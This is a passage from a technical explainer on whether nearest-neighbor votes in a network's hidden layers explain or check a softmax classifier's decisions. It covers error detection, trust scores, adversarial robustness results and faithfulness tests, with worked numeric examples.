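The blurry digit's fifth neighbor is 0.60 away. If 300 of 1,000 correctly classified held-out digits have a fifth neighbor farther away than that, the distance is ordinary. If only five do, the training set contains few digits like this one and provides little support for either the head's decision or the vote.

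*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses this kind of percentile in a system that detects image classifiers' errors. It measures distance only to training examples of the predicted class, because distances to the whole training set became misleading on naturally shifted images. When the head and the vote disagree, it makes sense to compute a percentile for each one's class. An input far from both classes is unfamiliar. If the input is an ordinary distance from the vote's class but unusually far from the head's, that is a reason to doubt the head.

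An unfamiliar input can still be classified correctly. Shin and Kim tested many error detectors on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and other shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples of any class had an AUROC of 0.49. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct prediction a better score than a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

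Papernot and McDaniel tested credibility on images that their networks had no basis for classifying. When the digit network received letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the softmax head's top probability averaged 33%. When it received digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 9% and 31%. When the house-number network received photographs of animals and vehicles, they were 15% and 52%.

Comparing those averages directly is misleading because the two scales differ. Credibility is a p-value, which averages about 50% or more on familiar inputs, whereas the softmax probability was above 80% for most familiar inputs. Both measures therefore fall sharply on unfamiliar images. The averages show that low credibility is a useful warning, but they don't show that it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than a low softmax probability does.

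### Manipulated inputs

Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. Papernot and McDaniel created them with three methods. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the network's loss. The basic iterative method does this repeatedly in smaller steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest alteration that changes the head's prediction. The table shows how often the head and the multi-layer vote still predicted the true class.

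| Dataset | Attack | Head accuracy | Vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Fast gradient sign | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | Fast gradient sign | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | Basic iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
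| GTSRB | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

On MNIST, the accuracies imply that the vote and the head disagreed on at least 93.7% of the Carlini–Wagner images and at least 16.1% of the basic iterative ones. The Carlini–Wagner figure is probably higher because those images barely cross the head's boundary, so most of their neighbors still come from the true class. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the basic iterative method gives an image some features of the wrong class, which would place it among that class's training examples.

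They attribute the recovered answers to the first layers, where the neighbors of an altered image still tend to belong to its true class. A vote at the last hidden layer alone might miss the manipulation, so the fifth check uses earlier layers. Early votes often differ from the head's decision on ordinary inputs too, especially photographs, so a conflict between layers is suspicious only if it is rare among unaltered inputs of the same kind. An image uploaded by a stranger who would benefit from a wrong answer also deserves more suspicion than one from the developer's own scanner.

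An attacker who knows about the vote can also target it. Papernot and McDaniel tried this by altering images until their first-layer representations resembled that of an image from another class. The attack changed the vote's answer on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They argue that the images that changed the vote had become ambiguous to people too, or showed the wrong digit. Even so, agreement between the head and the vote can't rule out manipulation.

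### Divergence as an error flag

A head error becomes a serious possibility when the vote against the head is stable and has a wide margin, the neighbors' labels are correct, and their distances from the input are ordinary. But in the six-point example, where the neighbors differ from the input mainly in a direction the head ignores, the disagreement could pass all of these checks whether or not the head is right.

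In the constructed table of 10,000 inputs, the head is wrong on 250 of the 400 divergences (62.5%), compared with 350 of the 9,600 inputs where the vote agrees with it (3.6%). Its error rate across all inputs is 6.0%. A reviewer who checked every divergence would therefore find 250 errors, while 400 inputs chosen at random would contain about 24.

However, disagreement would not flag 350 of the head's 600 errors, because the vote chose the same wrong class. In an example from Bilgin and Gunestas, a network classified a versicolor iris as virginica, and nine of the 11 training flowers with the most similar measurements were virginica. They searched on the measurements themselves, not in a hidden layer, but the problem is the same because both readouts can misclassify an input that resembles another class.

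Of the 400 divergences in the table, the vote is right on 140, the head on 150, and neither on the remaining 110. The head is therefore probably wrong in any one divergence, but the vote is probably wrong too, so a divergence is not enough reason to accept the vote's answer.

Overall accuracy determines which of the two is right more often on divergences. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from the inputs on which they disagree:

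150 − 140 = 9,400 − 9,390

Using the vote's answer whenever it differs from the head's would therefore give ten fewer correct answers. On SVHN, the same policy would raise accuracy by 0.3 points, since Papernot and McDaniel's vote was that much more accurate than the head. Using the vote only when the head has low confidence can give a different result.

The 62.5% comes from invented counts, so developers need to build this table from their own labeled held-out data. They can also split the disagreements by the results of the earlier checks, to see whether stable votes with wide margins identify more errors. A fair test compares the flag with low softmax confidence when each selects the same number of inputs for review. In this example, developers would take the 400 inputs with the lowest top probability and count the errors among them. If there are more than 250, low confidence is the better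 flag.

### The trust score

The best-known graded version of this flag is the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define as

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, after a filter removes a chosen share of the examples in the sparsest regions. This keeps outliers from counting as the nearest example of their class.

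Without the filter, the blurry digit's nearest 4 is 0.40 away and its nearest example of any other class, a 9, is 0.22 away. The head predicts 4, so the trust score is about 0.22 / 0.40 = 0.55. A score below 1 means that the nearest training example belongs to a class other than the predicted one, so the head and the neighbor vote disagree at k = 1. The score also measures how strong the conflict is, and it can rank inputs on which the head and the nearest neighbor agree.

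Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a high score means the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for an input, and a low score means it disagrees. The proof assumes that an input clearly closer to one class's dense region than to another's is more likely to belong to the closer class, which is much of what a user of neighbor distances would like to establish. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the score detects errors, because even the best possible classifier makes many mistakes where classes overlap.

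In their experiments on five small datasets, the score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence. The advantage shrank as they trained a digit network to higher accuracy. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 the score gave little or no improvement, and they call the CIFAR-100 outcome "essentially a negative result". Using the logits or the preceding layer made little difference.

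Later comparisons also favor softmax confidence on images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested the trust score and several other methods on six datasets, and the benchmark found that none consistently beat the softmax baseline. Shin and Kim report these averages over 77 shifted test sets per network:

| Network | Softmax confidence, AUROC | Trust score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
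| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.807 |

The trust score matched or beat softmax confidence by AUROC in only 17 of 385 combinations of network and test set, which covered five networks. It did so in 130 when judged by the error rate as the system accepts more of its predictions. The trust score was still among the strongest of the detectors based on distances or other features of the representation.

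The trust score is still used for other purposes. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses it to estimate how far down the head's ranking the true class is likely to be. This estimate helps build prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability.

Shin and Kim's explanation for the weak results on error detection is that training already concentrates the differences between classes in the directions the head uses, so a distance that compares classes mostly repeats the information in the softmax probability. In their tests, measuring distances within the predicted class instead of over all classes improved a detector's AUROC by 5.6 points when the detector was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence.

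Adding a distance can even make error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) combined softmax confidence and entropy with the distance to the predicted class's average representation on CIFAR-10, and AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881. This result is weaker evidence than Shin and Kim's comparison because it comes from a single training run of one network and the distance ignored all other classes.

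Neighbor distances did help when Shin and Kim removed the 512 directions in which the representations vary most and used the remaining directions to measure the distance to training examples of the predicted class. Combining this distance with softmax confidence raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4, and by less than 0.001 for ViT-B/16. The combined detector still can't find confident errors on inputs that look typical of the wrong class, and a neighbor vote is likely to miss them too.

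## Testing whether the neighbors explain the deployed decision

When the neighbor vote and the softmax head choose different classes, the vote can't be the reason for the deployed output. The neighbors may still describe the representation. For the blurry digit, the vote gives 9 but the network answers 4. A developer could truthfully write that the network's last hidden layer places the digit among these five images, three of which are 9s, but not that the network answered 4 because these images won a vote.

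Matching labels don't show that the neighbors explain the decision, because the head may have computed the same class in a different way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a strict standard under which the stages of a faithful explanation should match the model's layers, and matching outputs are not enough if the algorithms differ. By this standard, the vote doesn't explain a softmax head even at 100% agreement, because the head doesn't measure distances to neighbors or count their labels.

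### The case for near-total agreement

One could object that this standard is too strict, since nobody can read millions of multiplications and any usable explanation must simplify. Yadav and Chaudhuri found that the last-layer vote matched the network's softmax decision on 99.8% of MNIST inputs, which would make the vote a very good approximation of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, and 99.8% agreement seems high by that standard.

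This defense is reasonable, and it succeeds if users only want to predict the head's answers to ordinary inputs. But people tend to ask for explanations when an answer looks wrong, and agreement can be much lower in those cases, as it was on the head's errors in the constructed table of 10,000 inputs. Even 99.8% agreement on 1,000 digits can be misleading, because if users ask about only the 50 least certain digits and both divergences are among them, agreement on the explained digits is 96%.

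The head and the vote can also agree on an input but respond differently when it changes. Suppose a clearer digit has the representation (2.3, 1.6), k = 3, and images A to E are the only training images nearby. The three nearest are C, E and B, so the vote is two to one for 4. The head also answers 4, with probability 0.52. Erasing part of a stroke then moves the representation to (2.0, 1.6). The head still answers 4, with probability 0.46, but the three nearest images are now A, B and C, and the vote is two to one for 9. A user who relied on the neighbors would expect the head's answer to change.

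Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how much a high fidelity score can leave out. Eshbaugh fitted linear models to imitate networks that predict numbers. Fidelity was the share of the variance in the network's predictions that the linear model reproduced. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, fidelity was 0.92. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

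| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear model trained to imitate the network | 0.67 |

The imitation captured 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, but it performed worse than a simple linear model, which the network had outperformed.

In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range. The imitation's fidelity was about 0.65 both within that range and in the top 10% of incomes. Its typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's within the range but 0.086 lower in the top 10%. A developer monitoring only fidelity would not have noticed that the network had become the worse model in the top 10%.

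These results compare fidelity with accuracy in linear imitations of regression networks, so they are not direct evidence about what a softmax head computes. They do weaken the argument that a vote reproducing nearly all of the head's answers must capture what matters about the head, since the most important part can lie in the few answers it doesn't reproduce.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that check an explanation against other inputs. Let f(x) be the head's class for input x and e(x) the explanation that the system gives. With k = 1, e(x) is the nearest training example. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same class:

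m_c(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

Here x′ is a random input from the distribution on which the system will run. Sufficiency also covers inputs to which the explanation applies but for which the system gave a different one:

m_s(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ )

In one illustration, a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. Consistency requires the same label for every photograph with that explanation. Sufficiency requires it for every photograph that contains a zebra, even if the system's explanation was a baobab tree. Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the whole system.

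Dasgupta and colleagues give two ways to define when a training image "applies" to an input. The image could apply whenever it is the input's nearest neighbor, which makes sufficiency the same as consistency. Users can't check whether it is the nearest neighbor without access to all the stored examples. Alternatively, the image could apply to every input within a distance τ of it, which is easier to check.

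Suppose the test set has ten digits, including the blurry one, and their nearest training images are A, B and D, all 9s.

| Nearest image | Test digits | Head answers 4 | Head answers 9 | Within 0.3 of image A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3, all with answer 9 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The blurry digit's nearest image is A, and the head answers 4. The head also answers 4 for the other three digits whose nearest image is A, so the blurry digit's consistency is 3/3 = 1. With τ = 0.3, image A applies to six other digits. The head classifies three of them as 4s and three as 9s, so sufficiency is 3/6 = 0.5. In this example, the head answers 4 whenever the system displays image A, even though A is a 9 and lies close to three digits that the head classifies as 9s.

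To estimate consistency for the whole system, Dasgupta and colleagues average this quantity over the n test inputs:

(N_same − 1) / (N_all − 1)

N_all is the number of test inputs with the same explanation as the current one, and N_same is the number of those that get the same class. An input whose explanation is unique contributes zero. In the example, the four digits nearest to A contribute 1 each. Of the five nearest to B, four contribute 3/4 each and one contributes zero. The digit nearest to D also contributes zero. The total is 7 out of 10, so the estimate is 0.70. The agreement rate at k = 1 is only 0.50, because the head's answer matches the label of the nearest image for five of the ten digits.

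Consistency and agreement can differ because consistency ignores the neighbor's label. If every displayed image had a label that differed from the head's answer, but each image always accompanied the same answer, consistency would be 1 and agreement 0. High agreement does guarantee high consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that consistency equals the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses the head's class at random, in proportion to how often each class accompanies that explanation. They also prove that this person makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible guesser. The best guesser does at least as well as someone who guesses the nearest neighbor's label, so at k = 1, consistency is at least 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate.

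An agreement rate of 99.8% thus implies consistency of at least 99.6% on the same distribution, which supports the defense. The 88.1% agreement that Yadav and Chaudhuri found on CIFAR-10 guarantees only about 76% consistency. This guarantee does not extend to sufficiency within a radius or to inputs from another distribution.

Estimating consistency is difficult because explanations have to repeat. With 50,000 training images and 1,000 test inputs, many of the nearest neighbors will appear only once, and the estimate will be low however faithful the explanations are. Dasgupta and colleagues show that a mean squared error of at most ε is certain if the number of test inputs is at least

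(number of distinct explanations) × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε)

With 50,000 possible neighbors and ε = 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1), the formula gives about 340 million inputs. That number is always enough, and fewer will often do. Still, the experiments also required many samples. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as its own explanation, true consistency was 1, but the estimate needed 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. When a nearest-neighbor classifier explained itself, the estimate needed more samples as k or the training set grew.

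Displays of five neighbors are even harder to test, because the same five images rarely appear together twice. If every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful system from one that scores 0.5 on both measures. Developers can get repeats by grouping similar explanations. For SHAP, a method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, rounding the scores to one decimal raised estimated consistency on a census dataset from 0.02 to 0.95. For neighbor displays, developers could group training images into a few hundred clusters, but the score would then apply to the clusters rather than the individual images. Sufficiency within a radius is probably the better choice, because it needs only enough test inputs close to each displayed image.

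Both measures also depend on who uses the system. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations with different shares of high earners. A method based on if-then rules had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). A benchmark score may therefore not hold for the inputs a deployed system receives.

### Changing the input

Consistency and sufficiency compare existing inputs, but a developer can also edit an input, for instance by deleting a word or erasing a stroke. If the neighbors explain the head's answer, an edit that lowers the head's score for its predicted class should also lower that class's share of the vote. The gap between the head's top two logits is a better measure than its probability, which barely changes when the head is very confident. The comparison also needs a larger k or a distance-weighted vote,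 because the vote shares of five neighbors are too coarse.

Wallace and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, although they had a different purpose. They measured the importance of each word by deleting it:

importance of a word = score of the full text − score of the text without the word

They computed each word's importance twice, once using the head's probability for the predicted class as the score and once using conformity, the share of neighbors with that class. On a set of movie reviews averaging 20 words, they counted the words that each made up more than 5% of a review's total importance. There were 5.79 such words per review with the head's probability and 3.65 with conformity.

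They then looked at the word "terribly", which is positive in a phrase like "terribly charismatic". They made 66 examples by taking positive reviews containing "great", replacing it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and putting "terribly" in front. They ranked the words in each example from most negative (rank 1) to most positive. "Terribly" was usually the most negative word or close to it when ranked by the head's probability (average rank 1.68), but not when ranked by conformity (average rank 7.9).

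The rankings also differed on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, where some words reveal the label because of the sentence writers' habits. In this table, rank 1 is the most important word in the input.

| Word | Label it gives away | Average rank by conformity | Average rank by head probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| no | Contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| competition | Neutral | 2.33 | 5.56 |
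| animal | Entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| outdoors | Entailment | 2.93 | 3.26 |

Conformity gave 14 of the 15 words they examined a higher importance than the head's probability did, and "nobody" tied.

Wallace and colleagues prefer conformity because its rankings are closer to how people read the sentences and to the known giveaway words. This preference makes sense in their system, where the neighbors make the prediction, but much less sense when the head is deployed. If deleting "terribly" makes the head more confident that a review is positive, the head does treat the word as negative. An explanation that leaves this out may be closer to how people read the review, but it is less faithful to the deployed model because it hides a flaw.

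The experiment is good evidence that the two readouts can respond differently to the same edit, but it doesn't show how often this happens at the last hidden layer, because conformity pooled neighbors from five layers on the reviews and two on SNLI. Average ranks also don't show how large each effect is, and the 66 "terribly" examples all follow the same pattern.

A fair version of this test needs a baseline. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a test for language models in which an observer predicts the answer to a related question with and without the explanation. For a neighbor vote, the simplest baseline is to guess that the head's answer won't change.

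Suppose a developer edits 1,000 inputs on which the vote and the head agreed. The head's class changes on 100 inputs and the vote's class changes on 100, but both change on only 40, each time to the same class. Neither changes on 840, so the vote matches the head on 880 edited inputs, or 88%. A user would predict the head better by ignoring the vote and assuming the head's class never changes, which is right on 90% of the inputs, even though 88% agreement makes the vote look like a good approximation.

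### Removing the neighbors and retraining

Editing the input tests what the fixed head computes from it. "Why did the network answer 4?" can also mean which training data led the network to answer 4. The neighbors could be part of that explanation even though the head never looks up training examples, because they may have shaped its weights. The direct test is to delete the neighbors from the training set, retrain, and see whether the answer changes.

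When a neighbor vote makes the decision, the two questions have nearly the same answer, apart from how training shaped the representation. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) describes how to find, without retraining, training examples whose removal flips such a vote. The system ranks the neighbors, deletes the nearest one with the predicted label, retakes the vote among the k nearest that remain, and repeats until the majority changes. If the sixth-nearest image to the blurry digit is a 4, deleting image A brings that 4 into the vote and turns a 3–2 vote for 9 into a 3–2 vote for 4. Deleting image A can't change the softmax head's answer until the developer trains a new network, which may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to image A.

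Yadav and Chaudhuri ran the retraining test on 500 random test images per dataset. For each test image, they removed the k training images nearest to it at the last layer and trained a new network from scratch. They recorded whether the predicted label changed (a flip) and how the loss on the test image changed. A rise in loss would mean the removed images had helped the network with that test image.

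| k | Flips, MNIST | Flips, CIFAR-10 | Average loss change, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images whose loss did not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | −0.41 | 30.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | −0.45 | 30.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | −0.34 | 31.2% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | −0.08 | 32.8% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | −0.53 | 30.3% |

The rest of the table suggests that the flip rate above 20% on CIFAR-10 is not strong evidence that the neighbors mattered. Removing one image out of 50,000 flipped about as many labels as removing twenty. With 500 test images, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points, so the rates show no trend in k. The loss also fell for about 70% of the test images, when it should have risen if the network had lost helpful examples.

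Variation between training runs is a more likely cause. Two networks trained on the same data usually disagree on some test images, especially when accuracy is modest. Fixing the random seed may not prevent this, because deleting one image changes which images are grouped together during training. A poor original run could also explain the widespread fall in loss, since every comparison is made against that network.

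Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training data contain enough information to make up for the lost neighbors. This fits the MNIST results, but it can't explain why a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped. They also scored images with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the loss on a test input, and removed the highest-scoring ones. This flipped 19% to 23% of CIFAR-10 labels, though they tested only 100 images and looked for influential ones among only 1,000 training images. The two kinds of removal flipped labels at similar rates, as we'd expect if it hardly mattered which images were removed.

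The reported results include no control that retrains on the full data, so they can't distinguish the effect of the neighbors from that of retraining. If that control flipped 20% of labels, the neighbors would account for only about one percentage point of the 21.2%, far too little to detect with 500 images.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses a better design. For each test input, it removes the training examples that a method ranks as most influential, retrains with three random seeds, and checks whether the retrained networks misclassify the input on average. The baseline removes random training examples from the test input's class, which matters because deleting any twenty cat images may make a network slightly worse at recognizing cats. The design requires a lot of computation, since 100 test inputs, six removal sizes and three seeds add up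 to 1,800 training runs per method.

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so they use approximations based on influence functions, which often found relatively small sets for simple text classifiers. These classifiers have a convex training loss, with no misleading local optima, so retraining noise is much less of a problem than for deep networks. A person who wants to contest a decision could argue that the examples in such a set are mislabeled or irrelevant. A developer could check whether these sets contain the displayed neighbors. If they rarely do, the neighbors are the wrong examples to show someone contesting a decision.

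Rajani and colleagues did include a random-removal control, but they tested the dataset as a whole. They found the 16 nearest neighbors of each example in a training set of 1,666 sentence pairs and counted how often each pair appeared. Removing the most frequent 10% and retraining BERT reduced its performance by 4.6% on average over three seeds, compared with 1.2% for removing random pairs. Raising the share to 30% reduced it by a further 6%, compared with 4% for random pairs.

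This is decent evidence that frequently retrieved examples are more useful for training than random ones. The experiment doesn't establish Rajani and colleagues' further conclusion that a prediction for a specific test example is "highly correlated with its neighboring examples in training set". Examples close to many others may be typical of the data, and losing typical examples could harm predictions throughout the test set, including for inputs that never had them as neighbors. A better check would compare test inputs that lost many of their neighbors with those that lost few. If the harm is concentrated in the inputs that lost many, the claim about individual predictions becomes much more plausible.

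### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of a network's decision should depend on the network. Hanawa and colleagues test this by ranking all training examples by their similarity to a test input, once in the trained network and once in a network of the same design with random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the neighbors reflect the inputs rather than what the network learned. The table shows the average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Hanawa and colleagues treat values between −0.088 and 0.088 as compatible with zero.

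| Model and data | Last hidden layer, Euclidean | Last hidden layer, cosine | All hidden layers, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| LSTM, TREC | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| LSTM, AG News | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Perceptron, Vehicle | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
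| Perceptron, Segment | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Searches on raw inputs don't use the network, so they rank the training examples identically whether or not it is trained, and the correlation between the two rankings is exactly 1. Hanawa and colleagues fail the measures that join all hidden layers into one vector and pass both last-layer measures. Passing the last-layer measures is generous for the Segment dataset, where their correlations are 0.62 and 0.60. An untrained network would rank that dataset's training examples in much the same order, so the neighbors there are weak evidence about what the trained network learned.

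They describe the test as a minimal requirement for faithfulness, but passing it doesn't show that the neighbors depend on the head. Their version randomizes the whole network. A developer can run a more relevant version by changing only the head. If we swap the weights and biases of classes 4 and 9 in the blurry digit example, the head's answer changes from 4 to 9. The five nearest images and their gold-label vote stay the same, because the search uses activations from before the head. A predicted-label vote can change, since the head supplies the labels.

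A plain distance search in the last hidden layer returns the same neighbors whichever head is attached. This is the clearest reason not to present those neighbors as an explanation of what the head computed, though they can still describe well the representation it received.

### A pass-or-fail protocol

Whether the neighbors pass a test depends on what the developer claims about them in the interface, so the developer should write down the exact claim and the passing threshold before running any test. If the neighbors fail, the developer has to remove the claim but may be able to keep showing the neighbors with a more modest caption.

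| Claim shown to users | The neighbors pass if |
|---|---|
| The network represents this input much like these examples | The ranking of training examples has little correlation with the ranking from an untrained network |
| The closest labeled examples support this answer | On this input, the vote matches the deployed output, using the number of neighbors on display and no same-class filter |
| The network gives the same answer to other inputs close to these examples | On held-out inputs, the 95% interval for sufficiency lies entirely above the chosen threshold, such as 0.95 |
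| These examples show how the answer would respond to a change | On edited inputs, the vote predicts the head's class more often than a guess of "no change" |
| The network gives this answer because it trained on these examples | Removing them flips the answer more often than removing equally many random examples of the same class, over repeated training runs |
| The head computed its answer from these examples | Changing the head changes the examples or their weights to match, and the examples' contributions add up to the head's score |

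The vote check and the removal test apply to a single input, so the developer has to repeat them for every explanation that makes those claims. For removal, ten training runs without the neighbors and ten without random examples of the same class may be enough to find a large effect. If the answer changes in eight of the first ten runs and two of the other ten, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02. Twenty training runs per explanation are practical for a small classifier but not for a large one, so the developer of a large one should leave the claim about training out of the interface.

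Neighbors from a plain distance search always fail the test in the last row, whatever their agreement rate. To pass it, the developer has to either use the head to choose and weight the examples, for instance through an exact decomposition of its score, or replace the head with a classifier that computes its decision from examples.

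## Tying the neighbors to the decision

To make the displayed examples explain the deployed output, a developer can either let the examples affect the decision or keep the head and use it to choose the examples. The first three methods in this table change the decision, while the last three change only the explanation.

| Method | What the examples account for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Back-off: the neighbors vote when the head has low confidence | The whole answer on those inputs, nothing on the rest | Confident errors get no explanation from examples |
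| ResMem: a neighbor-based correction to the head's probabilities | The correction | It does nothing if the network fits its training data perfectly |
| Deep weighted averaging: a weighted vote over the training set replaces the head | The whole answer, if the display covers enough of the weight | It requires training a new network |
| Contribution-weighted search | None of the computation, only a resemblance in the features the head used | Part of the agreement is built in |
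| Representer points: the head's score as a sum over examples | The score, apart from the bias | It holds only under a training condition |
| SimplEx: a mixture of examples that rebuilds the representation | The part of the representation that the mixture reproduces | Different mixtures can fit equally well |

### Back-off to the vote

The back-off rule from Rajani and colleagues uses the neighbors' vote unless the head's top probability exceeds τ, and it needs no retraining. They chose τ on validation data and tested the rule on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

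| Test set | BERT alone | BERT with back-off | τ for BERT | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa with back-off | τ for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original | 75.7% | 75.8% | 0.74 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.55 |
| SNLI, with edited pairs added | 70.5% | 71.0% | 0.53 | 76.8% | 77.3% | 0.40 |
| ANLI, written to fool earlier models | 47.2% | 48.5% | 0.95 | 44.4% | 47.9% | 0.96 |
| HANS, a test for shortcuts such as word overlap | 52.4% | 52.4% | 0.84 | 59.3% | 59.6% | 0.62 |

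Rajani and colleagues describe the gains on ANLI and on the edited version of SNLI as big. That's fair for RoBERTa on ANLI, where back-off produced about 112 more correct answers on 3,200 inputs. On the edited SNLI, the gain was half a point on 2,000 inputs, or about ten answers, which could be noise. On HANS, back-off raised BERT's accuracy by up to 6.4 points on pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, but overall accuracy didn't change, so BERT must have lost accuracy on pairs where the second sentence does follow.

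For explanation, the thresholds matter more than the gains because they determine how many answers come from the neighbors. On ANLI, the neighbors decide every input where BERT's top probability is 0.95 or less, which could be most inputs, since BERT is wrong more than half the time. At τ = 0.40, the neighbors decide very few inputs, because the top probability among three classes can't be below one third.

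A developer who uses back-off should report the share of answers that come from the vote and record the source of each answer. The votes here used 16 or 64 neighbors, more than most displays would show.

### Adding a correction from the neighbors

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, let the neighbors adjust every answer. They first train a network as usual. For each training example they then compute a residual, which is the correct answer minus the network's probabilities. For a new input, they add the weighted average residual of its k nearest neighbors to the network's probabilities:

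f_c(x) = P(c | x) + Σ_i v_i (y_ic − P(c | x_i))

Here y_ic is 1 if neighbor i has label c and 0 otherwise. The weights v_i fall with distance and add up to 1. The system chooses the class with the largest f_c. Multiplying out the sum shows what the neighbors contribute:

f_c(x) = P(c | x) + (vote share of c) − (average P(c | x_i) over the neighbors)

For the blurry digit, with equal weights for the five neighbors, class 4 gets 0.457 + 0.400 − 0.456 = 0.401 and class 9 gets 0.374 + 0.600 − 0.385 = 0.589, so the answer changes from 4 to 9. The head's average probabilities for these neighbors are close to its probabilities for the digit, so the head's terms nearly cancel and the result is almost the same as the vote.

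If the network fits its training data perfectly, every residual is zero and the neighbors have no effect on the answer. ResMem is therefore most useful for small networks or for datasets too large to memorize.

Yang and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-100 with a small ResNet, and accuracy rose from 56.5% to 59.7%. It changed 5.9% of the test answers from wrong to right and 2.7% from right to wrong. For a small language model predicting the next token, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 40.9%, slightly above the 40.1% that the next larger model reached without the correction. For a large language model, it rose only from 44.8% to 45.6%.

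The neighbor search added 4.8 milliseconds to the small ResNet's 15.9, and the total was still below the next larger network's 26.2 milliseconds. Storing the 50,000 training vectors took 15 MB. The language models needed a database of 1.6 billion tokens and an approximate search.

To avoid misleading readers, a display should show the head's answer before the correction as well as the final answer, because the examples explain only the difference between them. It also shouldn't present f_c as a probability, because although class 7 ends up at 0.01 for the digit, values can fall below zero on other inputs.

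### Replacing the head with a weighted vote

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* removes the softmax head and trains the network to predict through a vote. Every training example takes part, with a weight that falls with its distance from the input:

P(c | x) = Σ_{i with label c} exp(−‖h − h_i‖²) / Σ_i exp(−‖h − h_i‖²)

Comparing each example with the whole training set at every step would be too slow, so during training the votes come only from the other examples in the same batch. Each pass through the data took about 50% longer than for a softmax network.

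The new classifier was almost as accurate as a softmax network of the same size. Their accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on eight of nine datasets of tables, images and text. On the ninth, which concerns types of forest cover, the new classifier scored 76.0% and the softmax network 77.4%. As with a wrapper box, though, the examples explain only the new classifier's answers.

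The complete list of weighted examples accounts for the whole answer, but nobody will read all of it. For the blurry digit, the nearest five examples are three 9s with a total weight of 2.64 and two 4s with a total weight of 1.55. Three more 4s at a distance of 1 would add 0.37 each and change the answer to 4, but they would not be among the nearest five.

On some datasets, the closest examples can give a different answer from the full vote. The top five matched it on 98% of CIFAR-10 images, but on only 87% of Amazon reviews and 84% of question titles from Stack Overflow, a programming site. A display could keep adding examples until the rest have too little weight to change the winner, but for most test inputs this took a substantial part of the training set. It's more practical to print the displayed examples' share of the total weight.

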